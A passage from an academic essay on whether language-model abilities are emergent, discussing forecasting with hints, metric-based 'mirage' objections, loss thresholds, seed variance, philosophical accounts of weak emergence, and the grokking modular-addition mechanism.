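where C is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are constants to fit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained with 10^20 operations scores 73 per cent with a full hint (H = 1) and 5 per cent with half a hint. These scores correspond to z = 1 and z = −3, so a full hint adds 8 to z. A model trained with a tenth of the computation scores 27 per cent with a full hint, or z = −1, so ten times the computation adds 2. Without a hint, the 10^20 model has z = 1 − 8 = −7 and scores 0.1 per cent, which looks hopeless. But a model with 1,000 times the computation gains 6, which brings z to −1 and its unaided score to 27 per cent.

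Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast how a model trained with 10^23 would score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The model scored 25.9 per cent, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several families of models and three tests, using hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

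This is good evidence that some capability jumps are predictable from smaller models, but it has limits. The large models already existed, so nobody made these forecasts in advance. The method needs worked solutions or a stronger model, and the most accurate GSM8K forecast used a stronger model that could see the solutions. Both may be unavailable for an ability that no existing model has. The main results leave out families in which every model scored zero without hints, so they give little idea of how often the method would predict a jump that doesn't happen. And 10^23 operations is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

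Patel and colleagues take a related approach. They have a model read an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token, which can reveal progress before the model solves anything by itself. This roughly halved the error in forecasting accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computation. But those forecasts ran from earlier to later points in a single training run, which is easier than forecasting a larger model from smaller ones. The early improvement in loss that Wei and colleagues noticed on six of their tasks was progress of the same sort. (Marking only exact answers as correct can hide such progress.)

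### Does an ability stop being emergent once someone predicts it?

An obvious objection to Chalmers's account is that surprise depends on the observer. The GSM8K score of the largest model would surprise a forecaster who used a standard scaling law but not one who used hints. An ability can also stop counting as emergent without any new forecasting method. Once GPT-3 had learned to add, nobody should have been surprised when a similar model did too, just as Lloyd Morgan's chemist could predict the properties of every sample after the first.

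Chalmers can accept this, since he already calls emergence psychological. The claim that an ability is emergent is then incomplete unless it includes who found the ability unexpected and what they knew. With those details, it can be informative. "Nobody using a standard scaling law fitted to models of up to 10^22 operations would have predicted this score" is a precise claim that other researchers can check, though it doesn't describe the model itself.

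Bedau replies that weak emergence does not depend on the observer. If a genius like Newton discovers a shortcut for predicting a property, he argues, the discovery shows that the property was never weakly emergent, even when everyone had to simulate it.

The price of this reply is that it is very hard to know whether anything is weakly emergent. Bedau could not prove it for five cells on a grid with a two-line rule, and a proof for a network with 175 billion weights seems even further off. The usual evidence is that people have looked for a shortcut and failed, which is the same kind of evidence that misled people about chemistry in 1925. It is more convincing for the Game of Life, where everyone knows the complete rule and many people have studied it closely. For abilities of language models, the search for shortcuts is only a few years old, and hints have already made one apparently unpredictable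 score predictable. (As an empirical method, hinting would not count as a derivation for Bedau, but it shows how quickly failed forecasts can become out of date.)

Bedau's definition also covers things that nobody would call emergent. In another variant, 2-2 Life, almost every starting pattern grows into a chaotic mix of living and dead cells, and one can find the exact mix only by simulation. The wrong answers that a small model gives to 2,000 addition problems are similarly disordered, and one can find them only by running the model. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* tries to exclude this kind of randomness by requiring that the system's large-scale states be compressible, meaning that a short description can capture them. A model that adds correctly meets this requirement better than one that guesses, because "it gives the right sum" describes most of its answers.

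Bedau accepts that some weak emergence is only a limit on how people can find things out. He imagines a jumble of cells in the Game of Life that happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation is the history of each individual cell. A pattern called a glider gun can send out an identical stream, but that stream has a further explanation, because glider guns always produce evenly spaced gliders. In both cases, someone might have to run the pattern to discover the gliders. A language model's high test score could likewise come from a general mechanism or from many unrelated details, and people can't tell which from how hard the score was to predict.

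## The measurement objection: is there a jump to explain?

The way researchers mark answers can also affect how hard a score is to predict. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that marking probably accounts for the capability jumps other researchers had reported. On this view, a model gets gradually better at choosing each token, but its score under a strict marking scheme stays near zero until it is nearly perfect. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference (AIhub, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, 2024). Most of the later debate starts from it.

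In 2022, the paper introducing BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests for language models, had already reported that some jumps disappeared under scores that gave partial credit. Schaeffer and his co-authors turned this observation into a mathematical model and tested its predictions.

### Ten tokens in a row

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score counts the answer as correct only if all ten tokens are right, which happens with probability p^10. The expected number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p).

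| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.98 | 82% | 0.2 |

Between the first row and the second, the model's mistakes fall from four to one, and exact match rises by 34 points. Between the second and the third, mistakes fall by less than one, but exact match rises by 47 points. A plot of wrong tokens therefore shows progress slowing down, while a plot of exact match shows almost no success followed by a sharp rise.

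Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the scaling laws. The loss on a token is −ln p, so p = e^(−loss), and the chance of getting ten tokens right is e^(−10 × loss). The losses in the three rows are 0.51, 0.11 and 0.02, so each is about a fifth of the one before. A power law with no floor produces this pattern if each model is larger than the last by the same factor.

But this works only if the loss on the answers falls quickly. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier as a round figure for loss on ordinary text, reducing the loss to a fifth would take about 10^14 times as much computation. So the smooth decline of average loss doesn't by itself explain a jump in arithmetic. Loss on sums must be falling much faster than loss on text in general, and the scaling law for average loss doesn't explain why.

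The assumption of independence is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always got either the whole answer right or every token wrong, exact match would equal p, and the scores in the table would be 60, 90 and 98 per cent. Real errors probably fall between this extreme and full independence. Forgetting a carry may spoil one digit of a sum, while misreading the question may spoil all of them.

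We can apply the same arithmetic to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition. The answer to 556 plus 497 is 1,053, which has four digits. If we treat each digit as a token and assume independence, the chance of getting a digit right is the fourth root of the score. Scores of less than 1 per cent, 8 per cent and 80 per cent correspond to less than 32 per cent, 53 per cent and 95 per cent of digits. The model with 6.7 billion parameters could have been getting almost a third of the digits right, well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, while its score was close to zero. The improvement from 53 to 95 per cent is still large, but it starts well above the level of guessing.

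### Tests that cannot register a low score

A small test can make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and then to 0.6, exact match on a ten-token answer rises from 0.01 per cent to 0.1 and then to 0.6 per cent. The third model is nearly 60 times as likely as the first to answer correctly. But on a test of 100 questions, the third model still has a better than even chance of getting none right, so a researcher could easily record three zeros and conclude that nothing had changed.

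One remedy is to ask more questions. Another is to let the model retry the same question until it succeeds and estimate its chance of success from the number of attempts. Patel and colleagues describe one such method, PassUntil, which makes the chance of solving individual problems predictable from smaller models.

Averaging can also hide changes in performance. Berti and colleagues report that Wu and Lo sorted the questions of several tests by difficulty and found different trends for hard and easy questions. As models grew, their scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while their scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. These opposing trends cancelled out, keeping the average flat until both turned upward and it rose suddenly. The evidence comes mainly from multiple-choice questions, though.

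### How the objection fared in tests

Schaeffer and colleagues made three predictions about GPT-3:

1. If one keeps the same answers but counts wrong tokens instead of exact matches, the jump should give way to smooth improvement.
2. On a large enough test, small models should score above chance even under exact match.
3. As answers get longer, exact match should fall roughly geometrically, while the number of wrong tokens should grow roughly in proportion to length.

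They tested the three predictions on the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. They measured errors by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. All three held approximately.

Berti and colleagues think the results are weaker than they look. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, the edit distance is only one token, but the answer is wrong by 7,000. They also point out that the curves for the larger test use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent looks modest. The first criticism shows that edit distance is a poor measure of skill at arithmetic. It counts less against the claim that the model's choice of tokens improves gradually, which is all the first prediction requires. A more basic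 limitation is that each curve has only four points, one for each model, and many curves would look smooth through four points.

The second set of tests used BIG-bench. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had compiled a list of emergent abilities by hand, and Schaeffer and colleagues checked which metrics these abilities appeared under. They appeared under only 4 of the 39 preferred metrics, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of them. Multiple-choice grade gives a model one point if it assigns the correct option the highest probability and zero otherwise.

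The 92 per cent figure would mean less if most tasks used those two metrics anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues reply, in effect, that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and the other scores did not show the jumps. They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some sudden rises would probably occur by chance.

They then took tasks on which the performance of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The jumps disappeared. This is the most direct test in the paper because it changes only how the same answers are scored. But the test was small. According to Berti and colleagues, it covered three tasks, one of which had originally shown no jump.

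Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy improved gradually with size, as usual. Then they gave a network credit only if it classified a whole group of images correctly. With groups of ten, a network that classifies 80 per cent of images correctly would score about 11 per cent, and one that classifies 99 per cent correctly would score about 90 per cent. The new curves resembled published examples of emergent abilities. They got a similar result with networks that reconstruct photographs when they counted only reconstructions whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

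Marking a network's answers in groups of ten doesn't give it a new ability, so the vision experiments show that marking *can* produce a jump. One still has to check, for each jump in a language model, whether marking produced it.

The measurement objection needs an extra step for multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong option 0.31 gets no point, and a tiny improvement would earn it one. But a test averages many questions, and if models start getting them right at different scales, the average rises gradually. It jumps only if models start getting many questions right at about the same scale. Something must then be affecting those questions together, such as the model learning to reply with a letter from A to D.

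### When only a complete answer is useful

The jump can still matter to someone who accepts the mathematics. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number can go to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For someone who needs the complete answer, a rise in exact-match accuracy from 0.6 to 82 per cent is a real and sudden change in what the model can be used for, even if its choice of tokens improved gradually.

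*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) extends this point to long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, the number of steps it can take with an even chance of making no mistake is ln 0.5 / ln p. At 99 per cent per step that is about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model take ten times as many steps with the same chance of making no mistake. The formula assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction, but in the paper's experiments accuracy changed over the course of a task.

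This reply is consistent with the mechanism that Schaeffer and colleagues propose, because a model's usefulness can change suddenly even if nothing sudden happens inside it. But the reply does show that a jump can't be ignored just because a different metric removes it.

The jump remains surprising unless someone can forecast p and convert it into the score. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, objected that the 2023 paper does not predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Later work partly addresses this objection. Patel and colleagues report that in DataDecide, a 2025 project, scores based on the probabilities of answers made five standard tests more than 80 per cent predictable from 0.01 per cent of the target computation. The measurement objection is strongest when, as here, the smooth quantity helps people predict the score they care about.

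### Jumps under continuous scores

A stronger reply is that some sudden changes remain when researchers stop using all-or-nothing marking. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models 12 tests repeatedly during training and plotted the scores against loss instead of the number of parameters. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice exam questions), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of maths problems).

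For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the questions. With four options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right only a quarter of the time, the rate expected by chance, averages 1.5. A model can therefore improve its Brier score a great deal just by becoming less overconfident, and the models Du and colleagues tested scored no better than 0.75 until they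 reached the loss threshold.

This weakens the LaMDA result, since a smoothly improving Brier score might hide a threshold in what the models know. But Du and colleagues found that scores start to rise at a particular loss and then climb gradually, without a sudden jump. They also checked continuous scores only on multiple-choice tests, where the threshold could be the point at which models learn to handle the format.

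It is also doubtful that models with the same loss always have the same abilities. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who further trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on Basque, adding some English for one copy. The two ended with almost the same loss on Basque text, but the copy that had seen English gained eight points on the tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar jump. All-or-nothing marking also hid a gradual change. The copy trained without English immediately began to lose its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but its choices did not change until around step 3,000.

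Gu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues also describe, found thresholds in loss itself. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. If the biographies made up too small a share, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above a certain share it began to learn them, and model size had a similar threshold. Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces loss most, so it does not learn the biographies until it is large enough or they are common enough. Because the researchers wrote the facts and controlled how often each appeared, this is cleaner evidence than a jump on a public test, though it concerns memorising facts more than reasoning.

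*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and between models of different sizes. This probability is close to the quantity that Schaeffer and colleagues expected to change smoothly. A review of research on the inner workings of models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

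### Success and failure from the same training

A jump can also come from training only one model at each scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, using the same data and settings but different random seeds. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not, with few in between.

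As the models got larger, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose, for example, that successful models score 90 per cent and failed ones zero, and that the chance of success at three sizes is 20, 50 and 80 per cent. The average score then rises from 18 to 45 to 72 per cent. A researcher who trains only one model of each size won't see these averages and may well record 0, 0 and 90. With another random seed, the scores might rise earlier, or rise and then fall.

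Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they scored each problem by the model's highest loss on any single token, which varies continuously, so the split did not come from exact-match marking. They also found the pattern in models trained to turn English statements into questions. Most of the larger models learned the correct rule and scored 100 per cent, but some learned a simpler, incorrect rule and scored zero.

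Training hundreds of large models would be too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights in the last layers with random ones, and trained them further on a mixture of exam questions and news. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the model with half a billion parameters sometimes scored near zero and sometimes 25 per cent or above, while the one with 1.5 billion consistently scored around the level of guessing or better. The runs also fell into separate groups by their loss on the answers, but not by their loss on the training text. These runs are a substitute for full training, and the models near zero had failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer at all, so the split partly reflects whether a model had learned the answer format. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning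 Sparse Attention Patterns* confirms the role of the random seed in Pythia, a family of models built for research.

Zhao and colleagues' results count against both sides of the original dispute. For an individual model, the difference between success and failure was real and remained when the metric changed. But the size at which a single curve jumps need not be the size at which the ability becomes possible. On the addition task, successful models first appeared at three layers, or at a width of two attention heads (a type of unit), but most models started to succeed only at larger sizes. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang surveyed 5,755 publicly available models and found no sharp jump on any of 12 tests. One would also expect this if individual models jump at different sizes, since averaging over many of them would smooth out the curve.

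### Are the abilities only learning from examples?

Lu and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection, about the source of the abilities rather than the shape of the curve. Researchers usually test models by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, and a model can often infer the task from them, which is called in-context learning. Many models have also had instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions. A high score may therefore reflect a model's ability to pick up a pattern or follow an instruction rather than a separate ability for each task.

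To separate these effects, Lu and colleagues tested models from four families, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, on 22 tasks. Without worked examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing and showed emergent abilities on just two tasks, according to Berti and colleagues' summary. One tested knowledge of Hindu mythology, which relies on memory, and the other the grammar of invented words. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential to the abilities that involve reasoning, and that instruction tuning improves performance without producing real reasoning.

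This is a useful correction to counting every task with a jump as a separate emergent ability. If 20 tasks jump because the model has become better at learning from examples, there is one improvement to explain instead of 20, but it still needs explaining. Large models learn from the examples in a prompt much better than small ones do. GPT-3's three-digit addition was already a case of this, since the researchers gave it worked examples. Inferring from a few sums that the task is addition is also different from adding correctly, and the small models saw the same examples but still got the sums wrong.

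The experiments are also out of date. Berti and colleagues point out that later models such as OpenAI's o3 do far better on reasoning tests, and doubt that the findings still apply. Better scores alone do not refute Lu and colleagues, who could reply that newer models are better at following instructions. But that reply would need new evidence, and it becomes less informative the more things count as following instructions.

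### What a smooth curve would leave open

If an ability improved gradually and predictably, it was not emergent in the 2022 sense. Schaeffer and colleagues challenge emergence in this sense, and they say explicitly that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, where he said there was no evidence that a larger model is more than the sum of its parts. That claim concerns emergence in something like the older sense, and the experiments do not support it, because they compare two ways of scoring the same answers and do not test how the model's parts work together to produce them.

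None of the older accounts required a sharp curve. Lloyd Morgan thought emergent steps occur within a continuous course of events, and Broad's definition does not mention speed. If a network gradually assembled a mechanism for carrying digits, its token errors might fall as smoothly as Schaeffer and colleagues found, yet the finished network would contain a mechanism that the early one lacked. A jump is not good evidence of such a mechanism either, because changing how the digit-recognising networks were scored was enough to make their scores jump. Berti and colleagues accordingly call an abrupt curve "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense.

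In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues that the abilities matter whatever the shape of the curve, because developers did not explicitly train the models for them. Changing the metric does not change how the models were trained.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends trying a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, changing the prompts, removing the worked examples, and looking inside the model for signs of progress that appear before the score moves, all before anyone claims that an ability is emergent. The first four checks can show that a jump came from the test, but only the last can reveal whether the model's internal organisation has changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says it is still an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect such a change.

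## Weak emergence as real higher-level structure

Suppose a large model contains a mechanism for carrying digits. The weights and the arithmetic already determine everything the model does, so one may wonder what the mechanism adds. The same question arises about thirst. The particles in a person's brain determine what the person does next, yet it also seems true that the person picked up a glass of water because of thirst. According to ontological weak emergence, a feature such as thirst can be real and distinct from its base even though the base fully determines it.

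### Having fewer powers than the base

Wilson, who defends this view in her book *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021), defines weak emergence by causal powers. A power, as she uses the term, is only what a feature contributes to an effect in given circumstances. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and falls when dropped because it has mass. She calls a higher-level feature weakly emergent if it depends on a lower-level feature present at the same time and has some but not all of that feature's powers ("a non-empty proper subset").

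The thirsty person's exact brain state has the power to move an arm towards the glass. It also has powers that depend on its details, such as producing one precise reading on a scanner. The thirst has only the first power, because the person would still have reached for the glass if a few neurons had fired differently. Since the thirst and the brain state have different powers, they can't be the same thing.

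Wilson also describes weak emergence in terms of degrees of freedom, the independent values needed to specify a system's state. A million freely moving particles have three million position coordinates. If they form a rigid ball, six numbers specify all their positions, three for where the ball is and three for which way it faces. Wilson argues that ordinary objects are weakly emergent partly because classical mechanics leaves out quantum details such as spin. She thinks gliders in the Game of Life may be weakly emergent too, but not just because people have to run the game to find them. She argues that a reductionist could accept Bedau's point about simulation and still deny that complex systems are distinct from what they consist of.

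Wilson's definition gives her an answer to Kim, who argued that the neural state underlying a pain already causes everything we attribute to the pain, which leaves nothing for the pain itself to cause. Wilson presents this problem as six claims that cannot all be true, and classifies philosophers by which claim they reject.

| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Higher-level features depend on physical ones | Substance dualists |
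| Higher-level features are real | Eliminativists |
| Higher-level features have effects | Epiphenomenalists |
| Higher-level features are distinct from their bases | Reductive physicalists, including Kim |
| Every physical effect has a purely physical cause | Strong emergentists |
| No effect has two sufficient causes, except in cases like two rocks hitting one target | Weak emergentists |

Weak emergentists say that the thirst and the brain state both cause the person to reach for the glass, but through a single shared power that acts once, whereas two rocks would each have their own power. Wilson compares this to a plane and its wheels, which both touch the runway when the plane lands.

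### Whether a subset of powers is anything new

One objection is that the thirst adds nothing if the brain state already has all of the thirst's powers. Wilson accepts that the thirst has no new power, but replies that a feature can make a distinctive contribution by having fewer powers, because those are the ones that made the difference. A different brain state would still have made the person reach for the glass, as long as it was also a state of thirst.

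Other critics doubt that the smaller set of powers belongs to a separate feature. John Heil suggests that a word like "red" only groups lower-level features that roughly resemble one another. Wilson answers that these rough resemblances may themselves be higher-level features. She admits that she has not ruled out views like Heil's, but thinks the burden of proof lies with people who deny what seems to be the case. The thirst might instead be identical to some simpler physical feature of the brain. Wilson replies that a weakly emergent feature leaves out information that the lower-level laws need to operate, so it can't be one of the features those laws describe.

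Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, compares Wilson's strategy with a related one and argues that its advantages come with greater drawbacks than they appear to. Paolini Paoletti, in *Not So Weak Emergence*, asks why only certain subsets of powers correspond to higher-level features. The question is fair because a base with ten powers has 1,022 non-empty proper subsets, and presumably very few correspond to a higher-level feature such as thirst.

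The main drawback of Wilson's definition for language models is its breadth. She argues that rocks and tables are weakly emergent. The version of GPT-3 that could not add would presumably have weakly emergent features too, so the definition alone does not explain how that version differs from the one that could. Explaining the difference also requires finding the particular structure that produces the correct sums.

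### Coarse-graining as the minimum

Krakauer and colleagues ask for this kind of structure. At minimum, they require a coarse-graining, which is a description in a few summary variables that still makes good predictions. A theory in these variables is called an effective theory. The variables "screen off" the details, so someone who knows the variables gains little or nothing by learning the details. For example, engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics, and economists can work with unemployment and interest rates without tracking every individual. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" in Anderson's title to refer to such new variables and the rules they follow.

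They add five conditions, at least some of which should typically hold:

1. **Scaling:** adding more components of the same general kind produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly into an organisation that calls for a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system itself uses compressed representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
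4. **Novel bases:** the system finds a new "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to encode regularities. (This is a different use of "base" from the lower-level facts that something emerges from.)
5. **Generalisation:** what the system gains from one task helps it with different tasks.

"At least some" is vague, so the test depends mostly on the minimum requirement, which rules out some striking curves. In double descent, a network's loss on new data falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again. Krakauer and colleagues reject some researchers' proposal that this is emergence, because simple linear regression can show the same pattern. They do accept a case from unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who studied an image-processing network. The statistical pattern of the network's weights changed in kind at the peak of the curve, and performance then improved. Krakauer and colleagues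 count this as an emergent capability because the change in the curve came with a change inside the network.

They think nobody has conclusively shown that the language model abilities researchers call emergent are general, missing from simpler models, and independent of memorised examples or shortcuts.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

One reason for their caution is that language models learn from human text. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence by where the complexity comes from. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts, such as molecules, follow simple rules and produce something complicated. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model extracts structured information from a complicated environment.

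Training adjusts every weight in a network individually, so the network might behave in an orderly way because training has copied one regularity after another into its weights, without producing any summary of them. Such copying can't explain how a liquid flows, because nobody adjusts its molecules one by one. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that to show emergence in a trained system, researchers must identify the local mechanism and the large-scale property it produces, as well as demonstrating good behaviour. In a flock, for example, the local mechanism is that each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the large-scale property is that the flock as a whole avoids obstacles.

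They also warn against reading too much into sudden improvement. A program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop, after which it works perfectly, but this would not make its success emergent.

### Does being trained for a result rule out emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues sometimes seem to go further and suggest that a designed result can't be emergent. They point out that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because engineers aim for the behaviour they get. The electric charge that quartz produces under pressure is a better example of emergence because nobody designed or selected it. If extensive training has "programmed" a property into a network, they write, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent".

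This does not follow from their minimum requirement, which concerns how one can describe a system, not how it came about. Two networks could have identical weights even if training produced one and a random-number generator happened to produce the other. The same summary variables would predict the behaviour of both, so if one has emergent structure, the other does too. Krakauer and colleagues' own examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocks and the visual system, whose parts evolution has shaped, so a history of selection can't exclude emergence on their account either.

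The objection is also stronger against behaviour than against structure. A company that trains a model on millions of sums aims for correct answers, but it need not aim for any particular way of representing digits. If the model arranges the digits in a circle, the company did not ask for that arrangement.

The design objection is right about evidence. If a model was trained on a task, the training could explain its good performance without any new organisation, so the performance is weaker evidence of new organisation than it would be without that training.

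### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They summarise intelligence as "less is more", meaning that an intelligent system uses coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with little effort, often by analogy. Physicists, for instance, reuse the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods but can't adapt any of them to a new purpose, so it is capable without being intelligent.

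Krakauer and colleagues think that language models have at best shown emergent capability. Models use a lot of energy, and Anthropic's researchers found "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which monkeys and humans learned pairings of symbols that changed with the context. Through trial and error, both developed the same pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Humans could also develop it within minutes of a verbal explanation of the task. In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated this effect of instruction in a language model.

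Energy use seems separate from emergence, since a system that wastes energy can still rely on a compact model of its task. The claim about adapting ideas is harder to dismiss. Answering it would require evidence that a model solves a new kind of problem by reusing internal structure it formed for another, and higher test scores would not provide that evidence.

### What Havlík's argument supports

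Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, agrees that researchers should look inside networks, but is much more willing to call their abilities emergent. He thinks disputes about metrics, loss thresholds and in-context learning miss the "fundamental ontological nature" of emergence in networks. He considers an ability emergent because it comes from many neurons acting together and belongs to the whole network, though no single neuron has it.

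He makes a good argument against tying emergence to scale. If people had only built very large models, they would never have seen small models fail and could not have used the 2022 definition, but the large models would have the same abilities from the same causes. He also replies to the claim that models only learn from examples in the prompt. He argues that examples are inputs like any others, so what a model does with them is still something the model can do.

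His positive case is harder to classify. He calls emergent phenomena "brute empirical facts" that belong to a new order of existence with its own laws, which sounds like Broad's view. He also writes that nobody can deduce from a description of each neuron's activity how a network generalises, "in principle and even more so in practice". If this were still true when the description included all the connections, the ability to generalise would be strongly emergent. But his reasons, that networks are complex, nonlinear and very sensitive to small changes, show only that the calculation is hard.

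At other points he relies on Bedau, and suggests that we can find out which abilities a network will acquire only by training it. This supports the claim that the abilities are unpredictable, or at most that they are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. He adds that we can't work backwards from a network's abilities to its neurons, and so calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". But we should expect the backward inference to fail whenever different sets of weights can produce the same ability, and this doesn't prevent us from deriving the ability from the weights.

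Havlík's view is compatible with ontological weak emergence, but his argument supports only unpredictability. Showing that a whole has a property its parts lack is not enough to establish such emergence, since, as Chalmers pointed out, this is true of file cabinets. Havlík also compares networks to gases. Scientists had laws relating the pressure and temperature of gases before they could explain those laws in terms of molecules. The closest counterparts he mentions for networks are the scaling laws, which do not describe how a network recognises a cat or adds two numbers.

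### A network that adds on a clock face

Researchers have found the missing kind of evidence in a much smaller network trained on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number m. On a clock, m is 12, so 10 + 5 = 3. *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) describes how Power and colleagues (2022) and Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a random selection of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

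The network soon answered the training pairs almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the others, so it had only memorised its examples. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network adds. It treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds them by combining rotations. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3. The network can combine the angles by multiplying and adding sines and cosines, because

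cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

It gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/m)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. With k = 1, the correct answer to 10 + 5 gets a score of 1, but the wrong answers 2 and 4 get 0.87, so the correct answer leads by very little. With k = 5, neighbouring numbers are 150 degrees apart, and 2 and 4 get −0.87. If one adds the two sets of scores, the correct answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1. The network adds up scores for several values of k in the same way.

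This description is an effective theory of the trained network. A person who knows it can predict the network's answer to any pair without looking at the weights. It is also much shorter than a list of all m² answers (144 on a clock). Nanda and colleagues checked that the network uses the mechanism by removing parts of its activity. The network's answers got much worse when they removed the values of k that the description mentions, but not when they removed other values.

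The case also fits Wilson's definition fairly well. The exact weights have the power to make 3 the winning answer and to fix its score to the sixth decimal place. The circular arrangement has only the first power, because slightly different weights would produce the same arrangement with a different score. Of Krakauer and colleagues' five conditions, the network clearly meets those on compression and novel bases. It generalises to new pairs but not to different tasks, and the structure appeared without an increase in the network's size.

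Nanda and colleagues also tracked the mechanism during training and found that it formed gradually, while accuracy on the test pairs was still poor. The network still held memorised answers, which interfered with its answers to new pairs. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, slowly removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy rose sharply only once most of them were gone. Dating the mechanism by the jump in accuracy would therefore place it too late.

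The result counts against Havlík's claim that nobody can deduce how a network generalises from what its neurons do, because Nanda and colleagues explained that for this network. It also shows that an effective theory can be evidence against one kind of weak emergence and for the other. The formula is a shortcut for predicting the network's answers, so those answers are no longer good candidates for weak emergence in Bedau's sense. But the formula is also the best evidence that the network has real higher-level structure.

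### Whether other networks use the same mechanism

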